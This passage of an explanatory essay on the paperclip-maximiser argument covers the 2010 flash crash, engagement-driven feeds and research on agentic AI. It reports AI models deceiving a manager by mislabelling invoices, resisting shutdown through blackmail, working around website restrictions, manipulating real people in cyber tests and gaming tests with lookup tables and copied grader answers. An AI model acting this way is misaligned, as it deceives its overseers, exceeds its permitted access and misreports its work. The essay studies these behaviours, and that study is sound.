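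The regulators' conclusion that the program triggered the crash was widely criticised, and the exchange contested it, as Fortune (2016) reported. Two of the regulators' own figures support the critics' view. The program aimed for only 9% of the trading volume, so other traders accounted for most of the selling. It had also sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and sold the remaining 40,000 mostly while prices were recovering. With the same settings, the program was therefore much less harmful once there were buyers.

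The CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16* reports that a human trader, Navinder Sarao, who pleaded guilty to fraud and "spoofing" in 2016, had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders in the E-Mini market. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. The later evidence supports Chilton's 2010 verdict that there was "no one culprit". The execution algorithm helped to set off the crash, but only in combination with a nervous market and many other programs.

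The evidence that the pause helped to end it is stronger. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the five-second pause let people enter, change and cancel orders, which led to the recovery. The company had an interest in praising its safeguard, but the timing supports its account, because the E-Mini reached its lowest price just before the pause.

### Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which posts or videos to show someone, and in what order. Typically it predicts how likely the person is to click on each item, or how long they will watch it, and puts the items with the highest predictions first. A video with an expected watch time of six minutes goes above one with an expected four, even if the viewer would later wish they had watched the second. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) states that the platforms used by billions of people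 rank content largely this way.

A system that reorders a list to keep people interested has a benign objective and a limited ability, but the list affects what people read, and they react to it. Several studies cited by Stray and colleagues found that sensational, moralising and hostile posts attract more engagement, so a system that maximises engagement will tend to favour them. Chan and colleagues mention a less direct problem, in which a predictive system improves its score by shifting users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

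Controlled experiments support part of this. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) models a feedback loop in which people's clicks change the ranking, which then changes what they click on next. In its second experiment, combining personalised rankings with a reward for engagement increased polarisation and led people to consume more ideologically extreme content.

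The effects on real platforms appear smaller. Stray and colleagues recruited 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit or X and installed a browser extension that could alter their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A control group saw the normal ranking. The others got one of five alternatives, such as a feed that promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts and demoted insults, or one that added news from reliable sources.

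On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which would undo roughly two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States. The experiment found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

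This was one of ten outcomes the team had decided in advance to test. Ten tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce an average of 0.5 false positives even if nothing had any effect, so a single small result deserves some suspicion. But an earlier experiment on X, which demoted hostile political posts for ten days, had found a similar reduction of 2.1 points. By contrast, experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, found no effect on polarisation from restoring chronological feeds, removing reshared posts or showing less from like-minded sources. The most likely explanation is that ranking has a small effect on political hostility and that only some changes to it help.

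Even that estimate may be too low, because the extension could not alter feeds on phones, where most use takes place. It also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so politicians and other creators had no reason to post differently, as they might if a platform changed everyone's feed.

The experiment also casts doubt on whether these systems are perfect maximisers. The alternative rankings reduced use of Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and Reddit by 12, as expected if the original feeds maximised time spent, but they increased use of X by 19 seconds. A less divisive feed could therefore keep people on X longer, so X's own ranking either did not fully maximise time spent or was optimised for something else.

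Courts have been considering a different harm, compulsive use by young people. In 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. A judge upheld the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the science behind such verdicts.

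The verdict concerned one person and the design of whole services, so we can't tell from it how much harm maximising watch time causes. But the experiment by Stray and colleagues doesn't refute the verdict, because the participants were adults and the extension changed which posts they saw but left features such as notifications in place.

### Wide deployment, coupling and outside intervention

Wide deployment can increase the damage a narrow system does and make it harder to notice. If only one factory used the paperclip program, customers could compare its flimsy clips with a competitor's, but they would have no better clip to compare if every manufacturer used it. Machines speeding up everywhere at once might also push up the price of wire. Recommender systems already pose this problem. A change of 0.027 standard deviations is too small to see in any one person, and researchers needed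 thousands of volunteers with altered feeds to detect it.

Coupling has a similar effect with a single program. The fund's algorithm could only sell one kind of contract, but other programs responded to its sales, and it responded to the volume they created. A recommender is coupled to the people who write posts, who learn what the ranking rewards and produce more of it. Neither program needs to plan beyond its own task.

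Outsiders could still intervene, though at very different speeds. The exchange's safeguard worked in seconds because engineers had installed it in advance, but action on social media has taken years. In August 2026, a judge refused to block a state law on personalised feeds for minors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Later that month, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to limit teenagers' late-night access and daily use in a settlement with state attorneys general (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement still needed a court's approval (California Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*).

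The resistance in these disputes came from companies and their lawyers. A feed has no representation of a court, so it does nothing to stop an engineer from changing the ranking. The exchange did not need access to the fund's algorithm to halt the fall in price. After the five-second pause, the price rose because buyers had come back, even though the algorithm kept selling until about 2:51 p.m.

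## What changes when the system is general and can act for itself?

Suppose the paperclip factory replaces its scheduling program with a general AI agent, which chooses and takes actions by itself over many steps. The manager gives it a browser, a mailbox, a budget of $50,000 a month and control of the machines. She also gives it the same goal as before, to make as many paperclips as possible. Assume for now that the agent is a maximiser and that this becomes its final goal, although nobody has shown that any real agent is like this.

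The old program had 600 combinations of machine speed and wire length, and an engineer could have tried them all in a couple of days. If the agent has 200 actions available at each step, there are about 10²³ possible ten-step plans. Nearly all of them are useless, but a few involve things that the old program could not represent.

### A paperclip agent with a mailbox

When wire ran short, the old program could only cut it into shorter pieces. The agent can read the invoices, notice that a competitor buys from the same mill, find out when the competitor's contract ends, and offer the mill a better price the week before. The plan requires some bookkeeping, contract law and negotiation. This is ordinary office work, and nobody at the mill would find the emails alarming, but it may put the competitor's employees out of work.

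The agent cannot take a safety guard off a machine, but it can write to someone who can, and its goal gives that person no more weight than the wire. A night supervisor might remove the guards after reading a message that seems to come from head office. The guards protected operators from the old program because they didn't depend on the software, but a persuasive email can get them removed.

The agent can also predict what the manager will do. Suppose a rush order of wire would raise this month's output from 2 million clips to 3 million, but would exceed the budget. If the manager discovers an unauthorised purchase, she will suspend the agent and output will fall to 1 million.

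| Plan | What the agent expects | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the manager first | 40% chance that she agrees | 2.4 million |
| Buy the wire without asking | 20% chance that she notices | 2.6 million |
| Buy it and mislabel the invoice | 5% chance that she notices | 2.9 million |

The goal doesn't require honesty, so the agent mislabels the invoice. The manager can change this by checking more carefully. If *d* is the chance that she notices, an unauthorised purchase is worth 3 − 2*d* million clips, so the agent does better by asking first when *d* is above 0.3. An audit that caught one in three unauthorised purchases would therefore be enough to make it ask. But *d* also depends on how well the agent can hide what it does, and a more capable agent might bring *d* back below 0.3.

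Unlike Stockfish, the agent can represent being switched off, and it doesn't need to fear death to have a reason to avoid it. The risk of suspension counts only as lost production, so avoiding a 20% risk of losing 2 million clips is worth 400,000 clips.

### Knowing what the paperclips are for

Breadth also removes a class of accidents caused by missing information. The old program made flimsy clips because it had no information about what a clip is for. A general agent has that information, and it can read the order book and the complaints. It can work out that a manager who asks for as many clips as possible does not want 50 million unsold ones in the car park, and it can ask her if it is unsure.

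*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject using the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's four kinds of control over an AI system. Under *explicit* control, the agent follows the manager's words literally. Under *implicit* control, it interprets them with common sense and stops when the warehouse is full. Under *intention-based* control, it works out her goal, perhaps a profitable month, and does what she probably wants. Under *delegated* control, it does what it believes she would approve of, without waiting for an order.

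Yampolskiy considers literal obedience unsafe because it produces the flimsy clips, and full delegation unsafe because it leaves the manager with no say. Between these extremes, an agent with more freedom to interpret an order is less likely to misread it but harder to predict. Uuk and colleagues say developers have lost control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, and treat this as a failure of implicit or intention-based control.

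An agent could understand what the manager meant without acting on it. Whether very intelligent systems would follow the intent of an instruction is a separate dispute. But a general system can at least be trained or told to follow that intent, unlike a program that knew only about speeds and lengths.

### Testing language models for instrumental goals

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He, Yuexin Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that gives language models ordinary-sounding tasks and checks whether they pursue intermediate goals that nobody asked for. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts roughly this, since a copy could keep earning if someone shut down the original.

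The team mainly wanted to know whether the training method affects instrumental behaviour. Some models, such as OpenAI's o1, learn largely through reinforcement learning that directly rewards them for achieving an objective. Others learn from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The team expected models like o1 to show more instrumental behaviour, and they consistently did.

A reading group that discussed the paper in May 2025 accepted the pattern but doubted the explanation. The researchers compared existing models instead of training their own, so the two groups of models may have differed in many other ways. Only DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 make a clean comparison, because DeepSeek has said publicly that it built R1 from V3. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, and the Claude model in the study had no counterpart.

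The group's other, more damaging criticism is that some of the prompts seemed to nudge the models, for example by suggesting an unconventional solution. A model that takes the suggestion may just be following instructions. A better test would train one base model in both ways and use prompts without hints. Until someone runs it, the study is reasonable evidence that language models can produce such plans, but weak evidence about how often they would do so without being nudged.

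Researchers have also tested how models react to the prospect of being stopped. In earlier experiments described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, leading models took harmful actions in invented scenarios, including blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. This is encouraging, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on such benchmarks.

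The post also describes newer failures in autonomous agents, such as altering records, hiding a change to some code and mislabelling a transcript. In some of them, the model had a motive of its own that conflicted with the user's instructions, such as protecting another model. The paperclip agent is dangerous for a different reason. It mislabels an invoice because that helps with the goal it was given, so it would still have a reason to do this if a developer removed every stray motive.

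### Restrictions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It describes things that Claude did on real websites while working on other tasks. Anthropic sorts these actions into four categories: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form when it should not have, reaching data that a site had restricted, and getting around limits on its own tool for fetching pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

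In most of the cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. They are still relevant to the argument because access is useful for almost any task. An agent that works around a restriction to finish its task is doing, on a small scale, what the theory of instrumental goals predicts. But training could explain the behaviour equally well. If training mostly rewards finished tasks and seldom penalises workarounds, a model will learn to use workarounds without maximising anything. We also cannot tell from a collection of examples how often this happens. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by ending live web access for its internal evaluations.

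### People as means

Anthropic considers those cases much less severe than several incidents in cybersecurity tests earlier in the year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one set of these incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

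Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, manipulated people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails. The institute attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they are not independent cases.

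This resembles the email that the paperclip agent sends to the night supervisor. The assigned goal, retrieving a planted piece of data, was harmless in itself. The models used real people to reach it, and they didn't need to dislike those people to do so. But the task also involved attacking a network, which made deception a much more obvious option than it would be in a paperclip factory.

The models may have mistaken the real world for part of the simulation. In an assessment of related incidents, Anthropic tested this by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. In those incidents, however, the models never abandoned the exercise for another aim, never tried to hide the evidence, and sometimes tried to stop the task. Anthropic thinks such offensive actions are unlikely in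 ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

People disagree about how much the set-up is to blame. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One is that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming such incidents on misconfigured tests rather than the models' goals, and later retreated from that position. Some incidents do fit that description. In another company's test of OpenAI models, a mistake gave the models access to the internet, and they broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. But misconfiguration cannot explain the British results, because the institute had switched on the internet connection on purpose. The connection determined what Mythos 5 could affect, but how it used that access depended on something about the model.

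Companies have since tried to make such behaviour easier to catch. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In the factory example, this would raise *d*.

### The Riemann hypothesis

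Before the paperclip maximiser, Marvin Minsky described a similar machine that might consume the Earth to build computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a larger version in which an AI turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and nobody proved it for 167 years. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

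In August 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported that Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function behave as Riemann predicted, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had discovered "working with Claude". *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes that phrase from a statement on his website. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two organisations that support Lean endorsed it the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent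 checks* (2026), Alpöge said he guided the search himself, from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Minsky's machine differed from Claude in several ways, and each could explain why there was no catastrophe, so the result doesn't show that Minsky was wrong.

Proving a theorem is a goal that can be completed, unlike making as many paperclips as possible, but a maximiser may still do a great deal of damage before it finds a proof. If the proof is its only goal, it has reason to acquire more computing power as long as this raises its chance of success, even from 99% to 99.1%, because the goal gives no value to other uses of the matter that computers are made from. Once Lean accepts the last line, the proof is complete, though the maximiser might go on looking for mistakes.

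The problem also turned out to need far fewer resources than a planet. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem applies only if extra resources would raise the agent's score, and they may not if the computers Anthropic already has are enough for a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, so even a single person may have solved it. Minsky's example needed a much harder problem than this one, though another theorem might work better.

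The failed attempt in August is therefore more informative than the success in November. Claude could not reach a famous goal with the resources it had, and it returned a partial result. More computing would have helped, so a maximiser with any way of getting more computers would have tried to get them. We can't tell from one attempt whether Claude lacked the motive or the means, but the result counts against the idea that a hard enough goal makes *any* capable system grab resources.

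Neither episode suggests that Claude is a maximiser. In November it worked with a mathematician who chose the direction, so a human oversaw the search throughout. The thought experiment is about a machine that puts finding a proof above everything else, and no one has built and tested one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, said people had named a proof of the hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium. His warning is about what the system is able to do, so the peaceful outcome does not refute it. Williams suggests instead that skill at mathematics and coding may not extend far beyond those fields, and that a model might prove famous theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Such a model would be more like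 a chess program than Minsky's machine. The incidents with GitHub and the government websites suggest that the Claude models already have broader abilities than that.

### Nineteen studies of loss of control

Uuk and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to grade the experimental evidence. They collected 19 recent studies of eight properties that writers on the subject think could lead to a loss of control. Three of the authors independently rated each study on whether it measured the right thing (construct validity), whether it covered all of that thing (content validity) and whether its results would hold outside the experiment (external validity). They settled disagreements by majority vote.

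A study marked "insufficient" on any of the three could support only a verdict of "speculative". A study with mostly cautionary marks received "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of its result, and one with mostly good marks received "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The team then combined the studies of each property.

| Property | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
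| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, the broadest evidence |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Two studies that agree, with low rates |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and pursuing the wrong goal in new conditions | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies with opposite results |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Two positive studies, but the strongest one is negative |

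Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control to be "weakly plausible" overall. This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. A serious danger could get the same rating if nobody had tested it well. Uuk and colleagues note that they chose studies partly for their influence, and that striking positive findings attract more attention than null results. Their selection was therefore probably biased towards evidence of danger, but it still supported only a rating of "weakly plausible".

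No study got a high mark for external validity. Better evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to obtain responsibly. For instance, to find out whether a model can really copy itself across the internet and survive there, someone would have to let it try. The incidents of 2026 provide a little of the missing evidence because they involved real websites and real people, but they were accidents and weren't designed to measure anything.

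The verdict on situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, matters most for the paperclip agent. An agent that does not know it can be stopped has no reason to prevent it. This verdict is also the least certain of the eight. Stricter scoring would change it to "highly implausible" and more generous scoring to "weakly plausible", because the tests do not reliably distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. The studies also covered only models released up to mid-2025. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

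Uuk and colleagues also describe a scale by Charlotte Stix and others that ranks losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to reverse. "Deviation" is low on both, "bounded" loss of control is severe but reversible, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. The website cases look like deviations, since Anthropic found little impact. The actions on GitHub were probably deviations too, because the British institute could work with the site to remove what the models had left behind.

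### Low risk and limited ability

The *Risk Report* argues that the danger of catastrophe from misaligned Claude models was low in July 2026. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do much harm without anyone noticing). It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the models did misbehave.

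METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low but, according to Mowshowitz's summary, questioned Anthropic's methodology.

The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The outside reviewers agreed that risk was low based only on the company's own account, but their criticisms are harder to dismiss as the product of selective evidence.

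Anthropic's claim about limited covert capabilities offers the same kind of reassurance as knowing that the paperclip agent is bad at hiding invoices. Trust on that basis may be justified, but it does not depend on the agent's goals, and it stops being justified once the agent gets better. METR (2026) had found some real limits in June, when it tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure. METR thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

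By November the margin of safety looked smaller. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR had already had this problem in June, when its 38 tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities.

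## Do more capable models exploit a badly stated goal more, or less?

If the paperclip factory scores its AI system by how many boxes pass the scanner, a more capable system is more likely to notice that the same box can pass twice. It is also more likely to be able to fill enough boxes honestly, and to understand that the manager wants full ones. More capable models might therefore exploit a badly stated goal more often or less often, and researchers have found evidence of both.

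### Larger networks in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to measure this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning to train small agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari shooting game Riverraid. They trained each agent on one of nine flawed proxies, then scored it on the intended goal. They also varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of roughly 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

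| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Effect of larger networks on the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No harm |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Rewards high average speed instead of short journeys | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Sudden drop |
| COVID-19 | Penalises harm to health too little | No harm |
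| COVID-19 | Ignores political costs | Sudden drop |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No harm |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No harm |
| Diabetes | Rewards low medical risk instead of low cost | Drop, but not a sudden one |

The clearest of the five failures involves a car joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but they reward the agent for the average speed of all the cars. Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and the agent controls an eleventh, which is waiting to join. If it merges, everyone slows to 20 metres per second, so the average is 20. If it stays where it is, the other ten drive at 25 and the average is 250 ÷ 11, or about 22.7. Staying put scores higher, even though the car's passenger never arrives. In the experiment, smaller networks let the car merge, while larger ones kept it from joining.

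This shift was hard to predict from the smaller networks, because merging a little more smoothly is not a step toward never merging. Pan and colleagues call such a shift a phase transition and conclude that extrapolating from weaker agents will miss some failures. A proxy that usually agrees with the intended goal offers limited protection. In most of the cases they checked, the proxy score and the intended score were positively correlated, and larger networks still did worse on the intended goal.

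Some of the drops are not exploits in the ordinary sense. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks did better at what the proxy rewarded, preventing dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. That is bad for a patient who struggles to pay, but another patient might be happy with the result.

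Greater capability can help even when the goal is badly stated, if the same skills serve both that goal and the intended one. In Riverraid, larger networks that learned to avoid shooting flew more skilfully and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and earned more points in the ordinary game. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start, where it could survive without firing. The effect can also depend on whether "more capable" means a larger network or longer training. With proxies that undervalued smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training did harm after an initial period of improvement.

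On balance, these experiments support the view that more capable systems exploit a bad goal more, but only for systems that learn everything from the proxy. An agent that has seen only speeds and positions cannot work out that people drive to get somewhere, however large its network is. A language model has read a lot about commuting, so it could notice that a parked car doesn't get anyone where they want to go.

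### Visible tests and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested language models that write software. Each of their 30 tasks gives an agent a written specification for a whole program. The smallest is a parser for a data format, about 1,500 lines long in the benchmark's own version, and the largest is the core of an operating system, at about 110,000 lines. While it works, the agent can run a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A second set of tests, which the agent never sees, checks whether those features work together, as the specification requires. The benchmark measures reward hacking as

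gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps on average, though even the strongest still had one. This is the opposite of the trend in Pan and colleagues' simulations. The worst gaps, measured at the 90th percentile, grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, since some small programs have parts that are hard to combine and some large ones are easy to divide.

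But the gap doesn't necessarily measure cheating. A model that tried honestly but couldn't make the parts fit together would get the same score as one that cheated. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is roughly the share of hidden tests that the program fails. Finding that stronger models have smaller gaps is therefore almost the same as finding that they write better programs.

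Zhao and colleagues found both deliberate exploits and programs that failed because their parts did not work together. When asked to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its program looked up the answers in that table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and failed every hidden one. In a database task, agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each type of query. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces could not share information. Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate reward hacking. Among the programs they inspected, deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common, especially among weaker models.

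The compiler case also shows how a search can select an exploit over a real solution. AIDE, the software around the model, generates many versions of a program and builds on those that score best on the visible tests. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the lookup table because it scored higher. Something similar happened on the simulated motorway, though there the exploit came from training rather than from selection by score.

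Another experiment helps to show whether agents were unable to do the work or had no reason to. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, which gave agents a direct reason to make the features work together. The database gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could have done the work earlier but had nothing to gain from it. However, the compiler gap rose by 25 points, and the gap barely moved on several other tasks, probably because the work was too hard.

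Other researchers have tried to detect cheating more directly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) lets agents read and edit the files that test their programs, but holds back some of the tests. Zhao and colleagues report that language models acting as judges detected cheating in that study better than the held-back tests did. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes so that software can detect when an agent exploits them.

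A customer who relies on the test report gets a broken program whether the model failed honestly or cheated. The difference matters for forecasting because honest failures should become rarer as models improve, but willingness to cheat may not decline.

### Ability, inclination and opportunity

To exploit a loophole, a model must find it and then use it. Longer and more open tasks also tend to contain more loopholes. Let *f* be the chance that a model finds a given loophole, *u* the chance that it uses one it has found, and *n* the number of loopholes in the task. If the loopholes are independent, the chance that the model cheats at least once is

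1 − (1 − *fu*)ⁿ

Suppose that a stronger model is four times as good at finding loopholes as a weaker one, but only a tenth as likely to use them:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a given loophole (*f*) | 20% | 80% |
| Uses a loophole it has found (*u*) | 50% | 5% |
| Cheats on a task with 1 loophole | 10% | 4% |
| Cheats on a task with 10 loopholes | 65% | 34% |
| Cheats on a task with 30 loopholes | 96% | 71% |

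The stronger model cheats less than the weaker one when both are given the same task. But people give stronger models longer jobs, which have more loopholes, and the stronger model cheats more often on a job with 30 loopholes than the weaker model does on a job with 10. Cheating could therefore become more common in use even as it becomes rarer on a fixed benchmark.

In Pan and colleagues' simulations, *u* was effectively 100%, because training reinforced whatever raised the proxy. Only the ability to find a high-scoring strategy varied, so it is unsurprising that more ability often made things worse. SpecBench mainly varied the size of the task and the models' ability to do it honestly. Neither experiment provides much evidence about models' inclination to exploit a badly stated goal.

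### Related models with different training

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer to measuring inclination. It gives models tasks that they can complete honestly but that also contain shortcuts, and it identifies exploits from a log of the model's actions. In one task, an agent has to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 took two steps because it looked through the folder, found a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied them. When Thaman removed that file, o3 solved the task honestly, so inability cannot explain the shortcut.

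Thirteen models from four companies had exploit rates between 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). The most useful comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek built both on the same architecture with the same initial training on text, then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks. In one, it read the script that checks submissions, invented plausible accuracy figures for a model it had not trained, and submitted an empty file as the model.

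This is good evidence that later training can make a large difference to models with a common origin, but it doesn't show that the models differed only in inclination. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, so R1-Zero may also have been better at finding shortcuts. Its later training differed from V3's in other ways too. The samples were small, with 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks for each model, so minor differences in the ranking mean little.

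Thaman also found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses exploits only while they can manage an honest solution. If so, more capable models would cheat less on any given task, but cheating would return when someone set a harder one. Simple changes that closed loopholes, such as restricting access to files, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, without reducing the number of tasks the models solved.

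### Language models in the gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017 in which an agent moves around a grid. In some of them, the agent sees one reward while the researchers keep a hidden score for what they want. Çağatan and Zhao did not tell the models the goal.

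The results differed from puzzle to puzzle. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a circuit but earns rewards for crossing arrows on the way. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off one arrow, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

| Boat Race | Reward the model sees | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

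Çağatan and Zhao call GPT-5-mini's loop an exploit, and they consider it a stable tendency because more reasoning did not bring the model close to Qwen's score. But the loop earned less visible reward than honest laps, so it looks more like a failure to find a good strategy than a clever use of a bad goal. In this puzzle, the more competent model did better on both measures.

Results from the tomato-watering puzzle suggest the opposite. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can also reach a square that makes all of them *look* watered. GPT-5-mini's visible reward exceeded its hidden score by 9.9 points, compared with 7.1 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. The Thinking version of Qwen3 had a gap of 4.0, while the version without extended reasoning had none. In both pairs, the model that reasons more had the larger gap and a slightly lower hidden score. Four models are too few to establish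 a trend, but these results are closer to Pan and colleagues' than to SpecBench's.

A third puzzle shows why good behaviour can be misleading. It tests whether an agent avoids a square that may interrupt it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it did not avoid the square, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect. When it was interrupted, it concluded that it had picked the object up. A model that understood the square better might have avoided it.

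Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Training raised that reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. The models were good enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering the safer one. Within this range, larger models did no better. All four are small by current standards, but the experiment supports the view that training on a bad proxy increases exploitation and that a moderate increase in size won't prevent this.

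### Learning to cheat

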